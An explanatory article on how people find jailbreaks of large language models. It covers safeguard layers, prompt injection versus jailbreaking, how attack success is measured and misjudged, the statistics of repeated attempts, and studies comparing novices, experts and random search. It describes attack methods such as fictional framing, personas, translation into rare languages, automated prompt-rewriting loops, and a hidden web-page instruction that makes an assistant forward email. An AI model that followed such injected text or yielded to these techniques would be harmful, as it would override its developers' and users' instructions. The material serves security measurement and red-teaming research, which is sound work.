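# How People Find AI Jailbreaks: Search, Skill and the Sharing of Successful Attacks

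## What a jailbreak is and how success is counted

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers try to stop them from helping with some things, such as making weapons or writing malware, and any measure that serves this purpose is a safeguard. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Some people look for jailbreaks with the developer's permission, to find faults before others do, which security workers call red teaming. Some play capture-the-flag, a security contest in which players score by breaking a series of prepared targets. Others are curious or want the forbidden answer. They all find jailbreaks by some mixture of trying many prompts, knowing what tends to work, and copying what worked for somebody else. It is hard to measure how much each contributes, because the result depends heavily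 on what counts as a success and what the number of successes is divided by.

### What stands between a request and an answer

A request to a commercial system usually has to get past several safeguards. One is the model's own training. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample answers and people's ratings, and part of that training teaches it to refuse. Another is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the application's builder that the software places before anything the user types. Many systems also use filters, or classifiers, which are smaller models that read the request, the answer or both and block what looks harmful. If the model can act, by running code or sending email, the surrounding software can also check its permissions first. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adds access controls and after-the-fact monitoring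 to this list.

Getting past one of these defenses may yield nothing. If someone talks a model out of its trained refusal, an output filter may still cut off the answer. Overriding the system prompt may get a bank's chatbot to write poetry, which embarrasses the bank but hurts nobody. A prompt worded oddly enough to get past a filter still has to make sense to the model. A failed permission check is worse because the result is an action rather than just text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious users will produce malicious output, an approach that relies heavily on the permission check.

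The layers also make it harder to tell which model answered a request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers kept flagged requests from reaching the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the company's programming tool noted the switch only in a separate log entry. A tester who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8.

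The same model was the subject of a public dispute over what counts as a "jailbreak". Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for all users from June 12 to July 1. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the report and thought the model was working as intended. In her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the model refused to review flawed code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, and they then turned its output into test scripts by hand.

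Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass minor. In its scheme a minor jailbreak reaches only into a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the mild reading. Still, it reported a check that others can repeat: every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red teaming. (How much a method must unlock to count as universal is something each study decides for itself, so "no universal jailbreak" means little without the threshold.)

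A similar argument followed when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. A screenshot of a model discussing explosives isn't enough to show that either happened.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model drop its developer's or user's instructions and follow an attacker's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. For example, hiding a line in a web page that tells an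 AI assistant to forward its user's email is prompt injection. Forwarding email isn't forbidden, but it is harmful here because the instruction came from the attacker. The two can overlap, and NIST gives the example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

The difference matters less to someone studying how people find attacks than it does to an engineer. Someone trying to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password and someone hunting for a jailbreak both type something, read the reply, change the wording and try again. If an attempt works, they can pass the text to a friend.

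There is also some evidence that the two kinds of attack share a mechanism. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what they call role confusion. They found that a model distinguishes its own reasoning from outside input partly by writing style, and that style has more influence than the markers that label the speaker. When the researchers reworded their attacks so they no longer matched the expected style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Both kinds of attack can exploit this confusion, but a success rate for one can't be applied to the other, because an instruction to guard a password is much easier to overcome than a refusal the developer trained into the model.

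### The same prompt can fail and then work

A language model builds its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse one person's prompt and answer an identical prompt from someone else.

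Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusal and compliance. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small downloadable models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label. Some of that variation is noise in the labelling, and a change from refusal to partial answer is less serious than a jailbreak. A closer look at one of the models found the most instability where the rules are vague, with 89% of copyright requests unstable and no self-harm requests unstable.

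Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, extended this point by sending 50 undisguised forbidden requests to Llama 2, an old open model from Meta. None succeeded when sent once. When each was sent 100 times in the same words, half succeeded at least once according to a model judge, and about 42% did according to the researchers' own rough reading. These experiments used models with no added filters, so they test only trained refusal.

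This much randomness easily misleads people about which wording works. Someone who rewords a prompt after every refusal and succeeds on the sixth try will credit the sixth wording, even though the first might have worked if they had sent it again.

### Success divided by what?

An attempt is one input or conversation that somebody submits to break a safeguard. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total, which may be the number of attempts, forbidden requests, prompts or people. If 100 people make 10 attempts each and 8 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 0.8% per attempt, but the share of people who succeeded is between 1% and 8%, depending on how many people the 8 successes came from.

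| Who scored the 8 successes | Share of attempts | Share of people | Separate discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, all eight | 0.8% | 1% | Possibly one |
| Eight people, each with a prompt of their own | 0.8% | 8% | Up to eight |
| Eight people, each pasting the same prompt | 0.8% | 8% | One |

The rate per attempt is identical in all three cases, and the rate per person is the same whether eight people invented their jailbreaks or copied them. Many logs also contain no names, so researchers use sessions instead, meaning runs of attempts recorded together, usually but not certainly made by one person.

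Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually have another denominator, the number of attack goals (forbidden requests), and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. Their main example is a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's own method needed only one success among 392 responses to each request, while the rival got a single response, so the two rates are of little use for judging which method is better.

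Plain requests to Llama 2, with no jailbreak method, succeeded at least once for 83% of the goals when repeated 50 times at a very high temperature. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap makes it harder to credit the ingenuity of the method.

Including acceptable requests in a test can inflate the success rate, because answering them counts as a success even though the model hasn't been jailbroken. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about using dating apps in that earlier study's list of 160 "harmful" requests. They also judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the list's ten political requests.

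Some newer trackers are more explicit about what they measure. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt will jailbreak a model. On requests about chemical weapons, this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. The estimate was under $300 for two of the four models it tested.

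### Who decides that an attack worked

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) sorts the ways of judging success into three types: a person reads the answer, a text rule checks it, or another model grades it. A rule works well when the target is a fixed string. In the online game Tensor Trust, an attack succeeds only if the model replies "access granted". Successful answers to forbidden requests share no such string, so early studies looked for the absence of refusal phrases like "I'm sorry", a rule that can count many failed attacks as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The refusal-phrase rule counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a model judge that graded whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they inspected had only translated the request back into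 English.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this error in *JailMeter*. They ran eleven published jailbreak methods on sixty malicious questions, collected answers from GPT-4o mini, discarded the open refusals, and had people label 330 of the rest. An answer counted as a success only if it showed an understanding of the question's original intent and answered it completely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports that 73 of the 330 were successes, so more than three quarters of the labelled answers fell short of this standard even though none was an open refusal.

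Huang and colleagues then gave the 330 answers to automated judges from earlier research. One, from a benchmark named JailbreakRadar, identified nearly every real success, but its error rates imply that it counted 305 answers as successes. Another, built on Meta's safety filter Llama Guard, counted none, and still matched the human labels 78% of the time because most of the answers were failures. The success rate for the same answers was therefore 22% by the human labels, 92% by the first judge and 0% by the second.

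JailMeter's own judge splits an answer into pieces and keeps those relevant to the original question. It repeats this selection until the evidence stops improving, then decides whether the attack succeeded. Its verdicts matched the human labels 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues used a smaller version of this judge to re-score the eleven methods on twelve models from the Llama and GPT families, and some methods scored far below their originally reported rates. These methods tended to restate the request, split it up or refine it over many rounds. In the process the question becomes milder, the model answers the milder question, and a lenient judge counts the attack as a success. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the questions and target models also differed from those in the original studies.

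When Mu re-ran six judging methods, using the same model for nearly all of them, three rivals beat JailMeter on its own data. One of them, StrongREJECT, had missed about three quarters of the real successes in Huang and colleagues' test, where a different model did the grading. A judging method's accuracy apparently depends on the model that runs it. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judges could match a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of answers and still under-report success more than twentyfold, because they classified compliant answers as evasions.

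Chouldechova and colleagues write the general problem as a formula. If the true success rate is *a*, and a judge counts a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of failures as successes, the measured rate will average *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). For a well-defended system with a true rate of 1%, a judge that passes every real success and 5% of failures will give a measured rate of almost 6%. About five in six of the counted successes will be mistakes, so a study of the people behind them would mostly reflect the judge's errors.

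### Tries, ability or copying

The industry has begun to rate jailbreaks partly by how people obtain them. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, has one axis for the effort and prompting skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack, and another for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique already circulating publicly gets the maximum score on the second axis. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also grades ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

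The three explanations for a success predict different patterns in the records. If people succeed mostly by making many attempts, the number of successes should rise with the number of attempts, whoever makes them. If skill matters, some people should keep succeeding on targets that are new to them, and in fewer attempts than others need. If people copy attacks, the same text should come from someone other than its first user, and other people's results should improve sharply once the text spreads. People can also copy an attack from one model to another if it transfers, meaning that it works on a model other than the one where it was found.

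Real attackers combine search, skill and sharing. The most practised attacker may also be the most persistent, and picking a good prompt from a forum and adapting it takes some knowledge. To separate these explanations for success, a researcher needs a record of every attempt, including failures, with its text, its time and some idea of who made it.

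## How far chance alone can go: the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Persistence is the only explanation whose effect anyone can calculate by hand. That calculation gives a baseline, and skill and copying need to explain only the successes beyond it.

Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds *p*. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

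1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 attempts, and reaching 99% takes 459. The odds are the same whether one person makes 100 attempts or 100 people make one each. In the second case, anyone who succeeds does so on their first try and will probably credit their wording rather than luck.

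The formula makes a strong assumption that attempts are independent. An earlier refusal in the same conversation can affect the next reply, so the formula fits fresh conversations better than long ones. An input filter that blocks a text will usually block the identical text again, so resending it rarely helps. Providers can also suspend the account, which limits *k*.

### Small chances add up

In a small example, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2. None worked when sent once. They then sent each request 100 times, unaltered, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 80% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 50% when a model graded them on whether they were specific and convincing. Reading the answers by hand gave roughly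 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

If all 50 requests had the same *p*, it would need to be about 0.7% for half of them to succeed within 100 tries. A single round of 50 requests would then produce no successes about seven times in ten, so the clean first round was weak evidence of safety. But about half the requests would also succeed within 100 tries if half had a *p* of 5% and the model never answered the other half. Nguyen and colleagues reported only whether each request ever succeeded, not how often, so their figures can't distinguish the two cases.

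*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to five small open models and collected 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples, it did so at least once for 74%. The most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%, and the least resistant, Llama 3.2 1B, from 16.6% to 99.5%.

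Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted one refusal in 10,000 as a success, 63% of the requests that a model always refused would have at least one false success after 10,000 samples. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge erred on that model's refusals no more than about once in 50,000, though it may have erred more often on other models.

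Models also respond inconsistently to prompts that already contain a jailbreak. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the same 313 requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0, for safe or irrelevant, to 1, for fully helpful. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got both a 0 and a 1.

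Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, still got different labels across five repeats. Some of this variation comes from tiny rounding differences in the hardware and some from the judge. At a temperature of 1, a single test of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many samples only 90% of the time.

### Rewording is also a lottery

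People who meet a refusal usually reword their request rather than resend it, and each wording has its own *p*. To measure how much *p* varies between wordings, Angell, Singhal and colleagues needed to estimate probabilities far too small to observe directly. They altered a copy of the model so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. This method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

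The researchers then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking it to make them more effective as attacks. The chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording and a 19% chance of answering the most successful paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be somewhat too high, but when the researchers directly sampled answers to the top paraphrases, harmful ones appeared sooner.

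Someone who rewords a request 25 times with no theory of what works will sometimes find a wording that succeeds. To show skill, they would have to succeed in fewer tries than blind paraphrasing needs, so a fair test of experts compares them with random search on the same number of attempts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the extreme end of this variation. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and estimated how likely each prompt was to get harmful information from four versions of Claude. Much of the risk came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability grew predictably as they looked at more prompts. In 86% of cases, a forecast from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a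 fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than sampling whole answers but is only a proxy for real help.

A crowd of people works in a similar way. If forum members can tell which prompt is best and copy it, everyone's next attempt has that prompt's probability of success, *p*, even if the average prompt in the forum is useless.

### Why success climbs slowly

When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average *p* into the formula gives the wrong overall success rate for repeated attempts. For example, if half of a set of requests have a *p* of 10% and the other half 0.1%, the average is 5.05%, but the formula has to be applied to each half separately.

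| Chance per try | After 1 try | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% for every request | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Half at 10%, half at 0.1% | 5% | 33% | 55% | 82% |
| 5.05% for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If every request had the average success rate, 100 tries would break 99% of them, but the actual figure is about 55%. Nearly all the easy requests are broken early, so further progress depends on the hard half, where another hundred tries break few more.

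According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injection attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The natural explanation for the shortfall is that some cases were harder than others, though attempts that closely resembled one another would also flatten the curve.

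When requests have many levels of difficulty instead of two, average success can follow a power law in the number of tries. Earlier experiments had found this pattern, even though the formula implies that the chance of continued failure on any one request shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked jailbreak data on 159 requests and found both the power law in the average and the exponential decline on individual requests.

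After *k* tries, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per try, *p*, is below about 1/*k*. How fast their share shrinks as *k* grows depends on how many requests have *p* near zero. For large *k* and small *p*, the chance of failing every time, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is close to e^(−*kp*). If the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1), averaging over them gives a share of requests still unsuccessful that is proportional to *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this density near zero.

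If *b* = 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the share of requests that have not yet broken the model. If that share is 50% after 100 tries, it falls to 25% after 1,000 and about 12% after 10,000. If all the requests were equally hard, it would fall from 50% to 0.1% by the thousandth try. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the share for one model, Llama 3 8B, did fall faster than a power law. Every request had broken that model within the allowed number of tries, so there were no especially hard requests left to slow the average decline.

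Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, described the spread of *p* across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, and fitted it to the results of 100 tries per request. Their prediction of the success rate after 1,000 tries was off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A short test will overrate a method that works very well on a few requests and never on the rest, because further tries add few successes.

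Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the open model Vicuna, though the cause is less clear. An attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests when they allowed one answer and 66% when they allowed five. If all requests had been equally difficult, the expected rate with five answers would have been 85%. A rewriting attack fell from 64% to 16% when they cut the number of answers from 25 to five, but they also cut its starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole drop.

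In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that the share of requests on which automated attempts broke the leading models of 2024 grew roughly as a power law with the number of attempts. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about a fifth of the time. People who copy a prompt from a single screenshot should expect something similar, since they saw the prompt because it worked, and it may have worked partly by luck.

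Repeated attempts don't always succeed. If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, more attempts don't help, and a tester can't distinguish a *p* of zero from a very small one. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally good, the result rules out a *p* above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Against a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, it still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts.

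Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to make an email assistant built on Opus 4.6 leak a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. On the same assumptions, the chance of success per attempt was below 0.05%, and a person with 100 tries of that quality would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding. But the attempts surely weren't equally good, and 6,000 poor ones are weak evidence of how a good one would do.

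### A thousand players with no skill

The same arithmetic gives a benchmark for contests and games. Suppose 1,000 players each make 20 attempts, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. On average there will be 200 successes. About 182 players will succeed at least once. About 17 will succeed twice or more, and together they will have around 35 of the 200 successes. If a reporter asked those 17 players what works, their explanations would all be wrong, because every attempt had the same chance of success.

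So a list of repeat winners is evidence of skill only if it is longer than chance would make it, and even then effort may explain the excess. Suppose the players keep the same 1% chance per attempt and the same total of 20,000 attempts, but 100 enthusiasts make 110 attempts each while the other 900 make ten. The number of repeat winners doubles to 34. It is also 34 if everyone makes 20 attempts but ability differs by a factor of eleven, with 100 players having a 5.5% chance each time and the rest 0.5%.

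| | Equal players | Unequal effort | Unequal skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Players with at least one | 182 | 153 | 154 |
| Players with two or more | 17 | 34 | 34 |
| Correlation of success rates between halves | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

A leaderboard that lists only wins can't separate effort from skill here, but the split-half reliability in the bottom row of the table can. The researcher divides each player's attempts into two halves, such as odd- and even-numbered ones, works out the success rate in each half, and checks whether players who did well in one half also did well in the other. If success is luck, the two rates are unrelated. The comparison needs to use rates, not numbers of wins, because the enthusiasts get more wins in both halves simply by trying more. Correlating win counts would also give 0.19.

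With 1,000 players, luck alone will seldom produce a correlation beyond 0.06 in either direction, so 0.19 is a clear sign of skill. With 50 players, luck could easily produce a correlation that large. The correlation understates the reliability of the full record, since each half contains only ten attempts. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the reliability of the whole record as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves. Here the result is 0.32, so most of the variation in players' success rates over 20 attempts is luck, even with an elevenfold difference in ability.

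Targets differ in difficulty too, and a player who picks easy ones will look skilled in both halves. A player-level model deals with this by treating every attempt as a separate observation and estimating

log-odds of success = player's ability − target's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). More attempts by a player make the estimate of that player's ability more precise, but don't in themselves raise it. The model can only separate ability from difficulty if different players attack some of the same targets. If the estimated spread in ability is close to zero, luck, effort and the choice of targets are enough to explain who won. In prize contests where a few entrants take most of the wins, this spread should be estimated before crediting their skill.

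Neither method can detect copying without the text of the attempts. A player who got a good prompt from elsewhere will succeed consistently in both halves and receive a high ability estimate. The same is true of a player who finds a good prompt by luck and resends it twenty times, unless the researcher stops counting at the first success on each target or puts all uses of a prompt in the same half.

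Another complication is that ability may grow with practice. If ability is fixed, the people who eventually succeed should already look better at the start. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) tested this prediction in other fields. Among people with long runs of failures, those who went on to succeed and those who didn't were statistically indistinguishable at the first attempt. Jailbreaking may not follow the same pattern, but it would be useful to compare early attempts with later ones in addition to using the odd-and-even split.

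### Part of what works is an accident of training

Part of the skill should be knowing which prompts work on which model. How much there is to know depends on why a prompt works. If it works because of the training data or the safety training, someone who understands those could predict it. But at least in small models, whether a prompt works depends partly on chance events during training.

A number called a seed controls the randomness in both pretraining, the first stage of training, and post-training, the later stage that teaches refusal. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (different collections of text). They made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models with one billion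 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, then compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt. To remove sampling noise, they applied the split-half method described above to models instead of players.

| What differs between two models | Correlation |
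|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run as well | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and the data recipe | 0.779 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Copies of a single pretraining run came very close. A second run on the same data lowered the correlation, and changing the data as well lowered it further, but by much less. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, even though the repeat began from identical weights and read the data in the same order. Small differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

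The data explained about half of the variation between models in average failure rate, and the pretraining run explained about a third.

The results for templates are more informative for someone choosing an attack. Over a thousand of the prompts came from 91 reusable templates. In pairs of models that differed only in their post-training seed, the best template for one model was also the best for the other 67% of the time. This fell to 27% when the pretraining run differed too. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. But a second pretraining run also reversed a quarter of the larger leads, where one template had beaten another by 10 to 20 percentage points. A second post-training run reversed only 2% of them.

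Prompts that were strong against one model in this experiment tended to be strong against others, with a high correlation of 0.811. How well a particular template suited a particular request did not carry over well. When the researchers subtracted each template's overall strength and each request's overall difficulty, the gap in agreement between copies of one run and separate runs widened from 0.210 to 0.525. An attacker could learn from other models which templates are generally good, but would have to find the best match for a particular request by trying templates on the target model itself, or by copying someone who had.

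It is unclear how far this applies to frontier systems. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, but all three sizes they tested are tiny by current standards, and three are too few to establish a trend. Their judge also recorded only whether a model refused, not whether its answer was useful. By that measure, the models failed on 53% of the jailbreak prompts, or 28% after an audit of the judge's labels. Commercial systems with failure rates of a few percent or less may have different weak points, because their developers have trained them against the well-known templates.

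Repeating the experiment on a frontier model would be very expensive, because a developer would have to pretrain it several times on the same data. Frontier systems also have filters outside the model. If a company replaces the model but keeps the filters, an attack that gets past them may be more likely to keep working than these experiments suggest, and an attack that they catch will still fail, even if it would work on the new model alone.

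## Experiments comparing novices, experts and random search

Chang and colleagues' results allow for some effect of skill, because an attacker can learn which templates are generally strong. To measure how much that knowledge helps, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't, or with random search, on the same target. Few studies have done this, and the best-known one tested a model that is now several generations old.

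### A 2024 study of 92 people

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who answered 5 or less as novices and the other 46 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and the other half had to work alone, which made four groups of 23.

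Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, and they told participants not to communicate with one another. Participants could take as long and make as many attempts as they liked, but each attempt had to be a new conversation. They received a $15 gift card. Annotators scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

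The experts did better than the novices. Their best answers more often scored 2 or 3, while some novices never scored above 0. The experts' total scores also tended to be higher. But neither measure adjusts for the number of attempts, so a group that made more attempts would also look more skilled. The label "expert" was also generous, since few participants rated themselves 8 or higher.

Of the 46 novices, 39 tried the forbidden request with no disguise, compared with 11 of the experts, and it never worked. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Although participants couldn't copy from each other during the experiment, 41 experts imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating online, often reusing the same keywords and names for fictional AI characters. Much of what the study measured as expertise was therefore familiarity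 with other people's prompts.

Novices who persisted came up with some of the experts' strategies by themselves, including disguising the purpose of the request. Their wording was more varied than the experts', possibly because they had no famous prompt in mind. Some presented the request as a way to keep somebody safe, a variation that was new to the researchers, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

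Both the model and the task were easy targets. In a separate test of 448 prompts collected online, Yu and colleagues found that requests for misinformation avoided a refusal between 31% and 40% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 4% to 16% for explicit content. GPT-4 was already much harder to break than GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence that people with little background could jailbreak a weakly defended model, but it provides little evidence about how much expertise helps against a well-defended one.

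A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices access to language models for biology work and found that 89.6% of them gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. It's hard to know how much jailbreaking this involved, because many biology questions have legitimate uses and some novices may never have triggered a refusal.

### What help from an AI added

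In Yu and colleagues' study, participants who could use ChatGPT as an assistant did not score significantly better than those who couldn't. The reported p-value for the difference in best scores was 0.116, although the reported test statistic, −1.44, implies a value nearer 0.15 for two groups of 46. Neither value is significant at the lenient 10% level the researchers chose. But with groups of this size, a test at that level would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about one time in four, and smaller differences more often. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit from AI help.

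The assistant's own safeguards were part of the trouble. Nine people asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. Others did better by asking it for a harmless-looking piece of the prompt or having it rephrase a draft. Seven asked for help because they knew that more complicated prompts tended to work better. One participant set up a loop in which the assistant wrote a prompt, received the target's reply and tried again.

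The researchers then automated a loop of this kind, in which one model rewrote prompts and another rated the target's answers. They ran it on 766 prompts that had failed in the human experiment, and 729 of them produced a fake news story within 100 rounds. Most of the 37 that still failed seem to have been impossible to fix by rewording, since they were one- or two-sentence requests with no disguise to improve.

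The test had no control group of prompts resent unaltered, so it can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of repeated attempts. If every round had an independent 3% chance of success, 95% of the prompts would succeed within 100 rounds, which matches the rate in the test. Whatever the cause, the automated loop removed most of the disadvantage of starting with a bad prompt, at least on GPT-3.5.

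### Random assembly against an experienced red-teamer

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a cleaner comparison of random search and human expertise, using the same 67 building blocks for both (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Twenty-three are core strategies, which are ways of presenting the harmful request. The others are optional additions: 21 supporting devices (such as giving the model a persona), 17 ways of converting the text into another form, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. A core strategy with its additions is called a variant, and there are more than 100 million valid variants.

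Software assembled the random pool of 1,000 variants, dividing them evenly among the 23 core strategies and choosing the additions by chance. One experienced red-teamer specified the other pool of 500 variants by hand, although the report sometimes uses the plural "experts". The red-teamer also had to divide the variants evenly among the strategies, so expertise could affect only the choice of additions. Someone free to drop the weak strategies might have done even better.

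The targets were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

The researchers screened the variants first because running every one on every request would have been expensive. A variant had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, before they ran it on all 72. The screening probably lost few good variants, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen 97% of the time.

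Automated checks tested whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained the harmful content, and an answer had to pass all three to count as a success. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the combined checks passed 2.3% of failures and rejected 23.6% of successes. These errors make the 75% threshold stricter in practice, and the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

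| | Random: 1,000 variants | Red-teamer: 500 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 universal (6.3%) | 385 universal (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 universal (1.8%) | 231 universal (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

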